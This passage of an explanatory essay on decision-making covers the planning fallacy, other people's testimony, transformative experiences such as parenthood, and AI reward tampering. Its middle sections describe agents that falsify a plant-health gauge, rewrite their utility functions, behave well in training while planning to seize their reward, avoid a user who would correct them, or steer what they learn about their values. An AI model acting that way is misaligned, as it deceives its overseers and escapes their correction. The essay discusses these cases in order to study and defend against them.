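| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled the past and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling the past made little difference unless the students also applied it to the current task. Those who did made predictions that were too long about as often as too short, so they were no longer too optimistic on average, but their individual predictions were no more accurate.

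In this experiment, a purely outside view would have been less accurate than the students' optimistic plans. The students said they typically finished assignments 1.3 days before the deadline, which would mean finishing after 12.7 days with a two-week deadline. They predicted 7.9 days and took 9.1. Perhaps a one-hour exercise was too unlike their usual assignments. Choosing the right cases for comparison is often the hardest part of taking an outside view.

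It seems better to move an estimate only part of the way towards past cases, as Smith and Winkler's diner does with the average restaurant. Someone with a record of her own predictions can do better still by checking how far she usually overruns them. The thesis students took 1.6 times as long as they had expected. A student who knew that this was usual for her could raise an estimate of 34 days to about 55.

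The planning fallacy is among the best-supported findings about people in this field. *Backward planning* cites evidence of it from a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks. It seems to be specific to people's predictions about their own work. When Buehler and colleagues had observers predict when somebody else would finish, the observers made more use of the person's past and overestimated the time.

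### Asking someone who has been there

Someone who has already taken an option can report what it was like, while an observer can only predict it. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested how useful such reports are by sending women on five-minute dates. Before her date, each woman received either the man's profile and photograph or a single rating of how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. She then predicted how much she would enjoy the date.

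The women who saw only the rating made much better predictions, with roughly half the error, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Yet three quarters of the women thought the profile would give the more accurate forecast. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that both groups said they would rather have the profile next time.

The experiment was small, with 33 women and eight men. The abstract lists only 25 women, presumably because the other eight supplied the ratings. But a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers, gave the same result. *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that a stranger's report could be as useful as a friend's. Replications by other researchers would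 be more reassuring.

Another person's rating is a good guide only if people's tastes are alike. Suppose that women's enjoyment of a date with the same man varies around his average with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, and that their tastes are independent. If one woman uses another's rating as her forecast, her typical error is

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14

because both women differ from the average. If she would be wrong by 20 when she imagines the date from his profile, she should use the rating. But if tastes vary by 20 points, the rating has a typical error of 28 and she should rely on her imagination. More ratings help up to a point. The average of nine women's ratings would have an error of about 10.5 in the first case and 21 in the second, where her own imagination would still be slightly better.

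Gilbert thinks people's tastes are usually alike. In Harvard Magazine, he predicts that if two randomly chosen people ranked a list of experiences, their rankings would overlap by 99%. He accepts that using another person's experience to predict one's own fails where responses vary widely, as they would for favourite numbers. The other person's experience should also be recent, because people are poor at remembering how happy they were.

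Borrowing another person's experience works because that person actually had it, and the advantage disappears if one only imagines their reaction. In the gambling study, people generally made larger errors when they imagined how someone else would feel than when they imagined their own feelings.

People who have taken an option may also differ from people still considering it. Most people who have run several marathons enjoy running, so their reports will mislead someone who hates it. Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning people to experiences, but outside experiments people mostly choose their own. Someone who wants to know what it is like to be a lawyer should therefore also ask some people who gave it up.

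Despite these limits, other people's experience can correct an error that an agent's own experience leaves uncorrected. For example, a colleague who drives the back road every day can tell the traveller that it takes 35 minutes.

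## Which values should score a simulated outcome?

The traveller can use her colleague's figure for the back road because they both want a short drive. But sometimes an agent knows exactly what an option will lead to and still scores it by the wrong standard.

Suppose an agent looks after a greenhouse, where a gauge shows how well the plants are doing. In plan A, the agent waters the plants. In plan B, it lets them wither and alters the gauge to always read 100.

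| | Rating by the agent's present values | What the gauge will read |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 |
| Plan B | 2 | 100 |

The agent's model correctly predicts both the state of the plants and the gauge reading. Under the rule of present values, the agent scores each predicted outcome by what it cares about now, which is plants, and picks A. Under the rule of predicted verdicts, it uses the predicted gauge reading as the score and picks B. The verdict could also be a reward signal or the agent's own later opinion. The agent knows that the plants will wither under plan B, so its choice of B doesn't result from an error in its evaluation, as the choice of an overrated plan in a long search does.

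If the agent can't reach the gauge, the two rules lead to the same choices, so we can't tell from a good record in the greenhouse which one it follows. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent may behave as its designers intend during training while planning to take control of its reward afterwards. Experience won't change the agent's mind either, because it expects a reading of 100 and gets one, so its disappointment by the gauge is zero. Its regret is 8 if we measure payoffs by its present values but zero if we measure them by the gauge, and by the gauge plan A would have given it a regret of 90.

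### Scoring the plants or the gauge

Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that many artificial agents would do the same. They imagined a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it chooses.

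*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out their argument for an agent whose reward is always between 0 and 1. Let p be the agent's credence that the box exists, and r the average reward it could earn without the box if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p, because the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Ignoring it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). If r is 0.6, the agent will prefer the box once p is above 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71. An agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists.

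Hibbard proposes that the agent infer a model of the world from its observations and actions, then compute the score from the model. He gives the example of judging his dogs' happiness when they are out of sight, which he does by evaluating his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film changes what he sees and hears, but he knows it is make-believe, so it doesn't change his judgment of their happiness. Such an agent would know that an altered gauge gives no information about the plants, and would score plan B at 2.

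Defining the score is difficult because a designer has to do it before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as a person's name and photograph, that it can later match to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. He supports the proposal with two worked examples and doesn't prove that it works for agents in general.

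Daniel Dewey, who also wrote about the problem in 2011, proposed agents that apply a utility function to the outcomes they predict instead of trying to receive a high reward. Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with a box that issues rewards. An agent that wants a high output from the box has a reason to tamper with it. But if an agent instead feeds the predicted outcome of each plan into the box as it is now, the box gives a low score to any plan that involves tampering. The designer can use the same box in both agents and change only how the agent uses it.

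### Changing one's own values

An agent may also be able to alter its values directly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, the program can replace its own utility function with one that gives the highest score to everything. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

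| Agent | Scores the future by | Assumes its later moves will follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the values it will have then | either its present policy or its later one |
| Ignorant | its present values | its present policy |
| Realistic | its present values | the policy it will have then |

Suppose the program has ten games left. It will win six if it cares about winning and one if it doesn't. The hedonistic agent changes its values, because afterwards every game will count as a success, and ten is more than six. The realistic agent predicts that after the change it would stop trying and win only once. It scores that future at 1, which is less than 6, so it keeps its values. The ignorant agent expects six wins either way, because it assumes it will keep playing as it does now. It is therefore indifferent to the change and may ruin its play by accident.

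Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results, but they point out that the realistic agent's protection covers only its utility function. If it now values a report that it has won, it may still alter the chess program to report wins. The agent therefore has to score outcomes by its present values, and those values have to meet Hibbard's condition of being about the games.

### When the present values are mistaken

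A realistic agent will protect bad values as firmly as good ones. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

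| How the agent scores its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | makes both rocks and diamonds count as good, and collects both |
| By its present reward function, allowing for later changes to it | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, as if that function would guide all its later acts | doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
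| By what the user intends, which it has to learn | goes to the user at once and collects diamonds |

An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function has no reason to prevent them, so the user can correct it. But it also can't prepare for a correction. It may spend a long time pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, have to clear them out to make room for diamonds.

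The agent that learns what the user intends is more promising, although it seems at first to break the rule of present values. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* argues that a drone delivering a sandwich must evaluate its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards. Suppose the drone thinks its customer is equally likely to want ham or cheese. The right sandwich is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts 1. If the drone guesses, it can expect 5. If it asks first, it will get 10 − 1 = 9. But if it scored asking by its present opinion, on which either sandwich is worth 5, it would get 5 − 1 = 4, which is less than the 5 for guessing, so it would never ask.

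The drone's aim, to bring what the customer wants, stays the same throughout, and it learns from the answer only which sandwich meets that aim. So it can follow the rule of present values and still learn, as long as those values refer to something it doesn't yet know.

An agent that learns its values might still try to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, compares such an agent to a child and studies when it has a motive to manipulate the learning process. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an agent that deludes itself directly from one that shifts the evidence towards values it can satisfy more easily. If ham is cheaper, for instance, the drone might word its question so that most customers answer "ham".

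As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues discuss designing the learning process so that its expected result is the same whatever the agent does. The drone's credence in ham is 0.5 before it asks, so its credence afterwards must average 0.5 however it words the question. This removes the agent's motive to steer the answer but not its motive to get one quickly, and it might even interrogate its user by force.

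Using another person's satisfaction as the standard doesn't help either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that has correctly learned to give people what they want might hand it out, because people who take it are easy to satisfy. It would be applying the rule of predicted verdicts to someone else. If the agent scored the outcome by what people want before they take the drug, it would not hand it out.

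### Becoming a parent

Some ordinary choices also change the person who will judge the result. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, considers someone who is deciding whether to have her first child. She imagines what it would be like, compares this with remaining childless and picks whichever seems better. Paul, a philosopher, argues that nobody can make the decision rationally in this way:

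1. To choose by expected payoff, the woman needs at least a rough payoff for each outcome.
2. The payoff she is interested in depends on what it would be like for her to have a child.
3. She can't know what that is like until she has one.
4. So there is no payoff that she can rationally assign to parenthood.

For the third step, Paul relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves. Paul adds that until then, Mary can't know whether red will delight or terrify her. Paul calls such an experience *epistemically* transformative. She thinks having a first child is one, because looking after a nephew is too different to give much idea of it. An experience is *personally* transformative if it changes what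 someone is like, perhaps by replacing their deepest preferences. For many people, having a child is transformative in both ways, while a first taste of Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, is usually only epistemically transformative.

Paul's conclusion applies equally to a decision to remain childless. It doesn't apply to someone who decides on other grounds, such as a moral duty. Paul accepts that a prospective parent may guess the right payoff, but she denies that a lucky guess makes the decision rational.

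Rules for choosing under ignorance face the same problem. A cautious agent might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she would still need to know how bad each outcome was. Someone deciding whether to try Vegemite could list two outcomes, "delicious" and "disgusting", but Paul replies that she would also have to know *how* delicious or disgusting it would be.

### What parents can tell her

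Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is so hard to imagine. She had a sister seven years younger and had loved a close friend's baby, and when she had a child herself, her love for it felt much as she had expected. She distinguishes not knowing which kind of parenthood one will get from not knowing what any kind would be like. A woman can't tell whether her baby will sleep well or whether she will have postnatal depression, but these are ordinary uncertainties to which she can assign credences.

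Paul would answer that knowing a friend's baby is different from having one's own. Evidence on how often parents are surprised would help. The Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague, Xie, survey parents before and after the birth to find out whether they feel they have learned something profound that only the experience could teach them.

Harman's other reply works even if parenthood is unimaginable. She describes a box that many people have opened. They all report an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated, and their lives seem more fulfilling afterwards. Someone who hears this has good reason to open the box, and would have had good reason to leave it shut if everyone had come away miserable, even though she has no idea what is in it.

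This seems right. Paul says that nobody can learn from a description what Vegemite tastes like, but the formula for expected payoff only requires a number for how good the outcome is, and other people can supply one. (A stranger's rating helped the women on five-minute dates in the same way.)

Harman worries mainly that parents may give biased reports. A mother can reasonably be glad that her child exists even if her own life would have gone better without him. If asked whether parenthood was worthwhile, she may answer out of love for the child. Harman thinks that talking to her will usually show whether her judgement rests on that love.

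But even an unbiased mother judges parenthood by the values she has now, which parenthood may have given her. A childless woman can learn from her testimony how she too would rate parenthood once she had a child, but not whether she should decide by that rating or by her own current values.

### Averaging and discovery

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed averaging as a solution to both problems. If a woman doesn't know what parenthood would be worth to her, she can average the possible payoffs, weighting each by her credence in it. Say she rates a childless life at 60 and, after talking to parents who resemble her, has credence 0.7 that parenthood would be worth 80 to her and 0.3 that it would be worth 20. The expected payoff of parenthood is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, slightly more than 60. She doesn't have to imagine a life worth 80 to think it likely. This answers Paul's point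 about "delicious" and "disgusting", as long as she has some evidence for her credences.

If her values would change, Pettigrew recommends a weighted average of the values of her different selves. Suppose that she now rates parenthood at 40 and a childless life at 60, but that as a parent she would rate parenthood at 90. If she remains childless, her values will stay as they are. With a weight of w on her future self, parenthood is worth

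40 × (1 − w) + 90 × w = 40 + 50w

so she should have a child if w is above 0.4. The calculation assumes that her 60 and the parent's 90 are on the same scale, which is hard to check.

The weight is also hard to choose. Suppose the greenhouse agent could alter its own values instead of the gauge, so that it would rate the withered plants at 100. By the same formula, this plan is worth 2 + 98w, which is more than the 10 for watering them once w is above about 0.08. A weight large enough to count in favour of parenthood would therefore also favour this plan. The agent could give some future selves more weight than others, but it would have only its present values to decide which ones deserve it.

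In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul suggests basing the choice instead on whether one wants to discover what the new life and one's new self would be like. A prospective parent can score this by her present values, because she already knows how much she wants to find out. Paul allows something similar for Vegemite, which a visitor to Australia might try as a fun, low-stakes gamble.

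The value of discovery is unlikely to decide a choice when the stakes are high. Harman's two boxes both contain a completely new experience, one horrible and one wonderful, so someone who cared only about discovery would be equally willing to open either. A person needs testimony to tell the boxes apart, and that testimony is likely to influence her choice more than her curiosity does.

### Education and moral growth

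The rule of present values seems to count against changes in values that are worth making. A student who thinks opera is noise is considering a music course, and she knows that most people who take it come to love opera. By her present values, the evenings she would later spend at the opera are worthless. The same reasoning would have kept many people from outgrowing the moral opinions they had as children.

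But the student's present values probably include more than her taste in music. She may want to enjoy more things than she does now, or to understand what other people hear in opera, and the rule lets her count both desires.

The course may also improve her judgement rather than replace her values, much as the customer's answer helps the drone. If she already cares about good music and is only unsure whether opera is good, she can treat her later opinion as evidence. How strong the evidence is depends on the course. Suppose her credence that opera is good is 0.5, and that the course would win her over 90% of the time if it is good and 20% if it isn't. If she is won over, her credence should rise to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If the course would win over 90% of its students in either case, her conversion would be no evidence at all, just as a reading of 100 on the altered gauge is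 no evidence about the plants. (This reply assumes that there is something about opera to be right or wrong about, which people may doubt more in matters of taste than in arithmetic.)

Moral growth is a harder case. A slaveholder might foresee that reading a former slave's memoir would turn him against slavery. If he wants to do what is right and has some doubt about slavery, he should read it under the rule of present values, because it may help him find out whether slavery is wrong. But if he cares only about the profits of his estate, the rule implies that he should leave it unread, and in that case the objection to the rule succeeds.

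The rule of predicted verdicts would get him to read the memoir, because he would approve of the change afterwards. But it would also send an abolitionist to lectures that he knew would make him content with slavery, since he too would approve afterwards. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war makes some people kinder and others more callous, and a callous veteran may be satisfied with what he has become.

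So the memoir is worth reading for some reason other than the slaveholder's later approval, but nothing he values now gives him a reason to read it. Someone else will have to urge him to, just as the user has to correct an agent that would rather keep collecting rocks.
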